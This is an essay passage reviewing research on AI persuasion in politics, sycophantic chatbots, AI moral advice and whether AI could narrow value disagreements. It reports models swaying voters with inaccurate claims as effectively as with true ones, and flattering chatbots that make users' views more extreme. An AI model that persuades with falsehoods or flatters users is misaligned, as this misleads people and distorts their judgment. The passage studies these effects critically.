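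*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for the task and could earn bonuses. The models moved people's attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length, written at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and a restricted one made about 12.

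Whether participants felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. So someone who changes her mind after a conversation full of apparent facts may be better or worse informed than before.

Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the models had initially raised agreement by 12.9 points, but only 1.9 points remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

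Elections are a harder test, because most voters already have a favourite. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that talking for about six minutes with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. According to PsyPost, about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

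Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* explains that models supporting Donald Trump also moved Harris voters towards him. Together, the two results show why persuasion isn't evidence that informed people agree. If each model had helped voters see which candidate better served their values, we wouldn't expect models supporting opposing candidates to move similar voters in opposite directions. David Rand, one of the researchers, told AIhub that even accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out. The models supporting right-wing candidates also made more inaccurate claims, so voters who talked to different models didn't get equally good information. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may not be true outside an experiment.

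### When the same chatbot unites or divides people

Whether a persuasive AI system brings people's views closer together depends on which argument each person hears. Suppose two people rate a policy 30 and 70 out of 100. Suppose also that an argument moves someone who disagrees with it by 15 points, about as far as in the 2025 experiments, and someone who already agrees with it by 4.

| What they hear | First person | Second person | Gap |
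|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Both hear the case for the policy | 45 | 74 | 29 |
| Both hear the case against | 26 | 55 | 29 |
| Each hears the other side's case | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Each hears their own side's case | 26 | 74 | 48 |

Outside experiments, people can choose a chatbot that agrees with them, and many chatbots flatter their users. Steve Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of such chatbots in 2025 with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants preferred chatbots that validated their opinions. Short conversations with those chatbots made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants also saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as biased, so people given a choice may end up in the situation described in the last row of the table.

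Suspicion of bias can also make accurate information less effective. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Accurate information from a model can therefore leave the two parties further apart if only one of them trusts the model.

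AI conversations can also change how people feel about their political opponents without changing their politics. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which Americans talked to chatbots that posed as members of one party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Chatbots that defied expectations, such as an apparent opponent who agreed, reduced hostility and made the parties' views seem closer together, but hardly changed participants' own positions.

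*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that an AI partner changed people's positions more than a writing task without AI did, but only when people argued for their own side. The size of a change doesn't show whether people moved towards their opponents or away from them.

### Moral advice from AI

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl studied moral advice more directly in 2023. They found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge the switch or the footbridge dilemma. People's judgments tended to follow the advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

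In a later experiment, the same researchers gave some people advice with reasons and others advice alone. People followed both kinds of advice about equally, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or from a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, an AI adviser that gave everyone the same answer could produce agreement on moral questions without persuading anyone with reasons.

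This seems to conflict with the political experiments, in which conversations with more claims were more persuasive. One possible explanation is that a sacrificial dilemma already includes the relevant facts, so people learn little from a chatbot's reasons. Policies, by contrast, have effects that most people have never looked into.

People also have to decide what principles AI systems should follow. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues asked 2,508 people to choose a principle for an AI assistant in a group task where some members had better positions than others. The assistant could either help the worst-off member or maximize the group's total. People who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose helping the worst-off member, and more likely to stick with their choice after learning their position.

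Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students almost never chose to help the worst-off as much as possible, but they could choose an income floor instead. Weidinger's participants didn't have that option, which probably explains some of the difference between the two studies' results.

### Whether AI could shrink the circumstances of politics

An AI system that made no mistakes about the effects of policies, and that everyone trusted, would settle disagreements about those effects, like the study in the carbon-tax example. It would still leave differences in weights, and it could expose disputes that nobody had noticed. It might help more by suggesting policy changes that people with different weights would all support, such as the carbon-tax rebate.

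If AI systems could do this for most disputes, people would have less need to vote even if their values never converged. Some of the evidence is encouraging. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who talked to an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed came to believe it about 20% less, and the effect lasted at least two months. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system. Partisans can evidently change their minds when a system answers their own objections. The Habermas Machine also shows that AI can draft statements that people on both sides will accept, in seconds and at little cost.

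The same experiments also give reasons for scepticism. A system that can persuade half of a policy's opponents could presumably do the same for the opposite policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI can also lead people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. They point out that the companies behind the most persuasive models could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A society might then disagree less because a few companies had chosen which position would prevail. People would also have a new disagreement over who should control the models.

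Even an honest AI system would not remove the need to choose between good policies. Everyone in a town might support safer roads near schools and better care for the dying, but the budget may not cover both. People who disagree about which matters more would still want to spend the money differently. AI could find more policies that everyone likes, but the order in which to pay for them depends on how much weight people give each one.

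The evidence so far favours the sceptics. The experiments show that AI can change beliefs and policy attitudes, and sometimes help people accept a common text, but none shows opponents coming to weigh their values more alike. That may be partly because nobody has tested for this. The persuasion experiments measured views on policies and candidates, the Habermas Machine's users rated positions on public questions, and the moral advice concerned single dilemmas. Most participants also spent well under an hour with the AI system, while many people now consult one every day.

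A better test would randomly assign people from opposing camps to one of three groups for a year. One group would use an assistant that gives checked information about both sides' arguments, another would use an assistant that tends to agree with its user, and a control group would use neither. Before, during and some months after the year, researchers would ask participants what they believe about the effects of several policies, which of those policies they support, and how much of one good they would give up for another. If only the beliefs and policy attitudes converged, we would know that the information had worked without making values converge. If the trade-offs converged too, the researchers would need to repeat the test with assistants from different companies to check that people hadn't just absorbed the priorities reflected in one model's answers.
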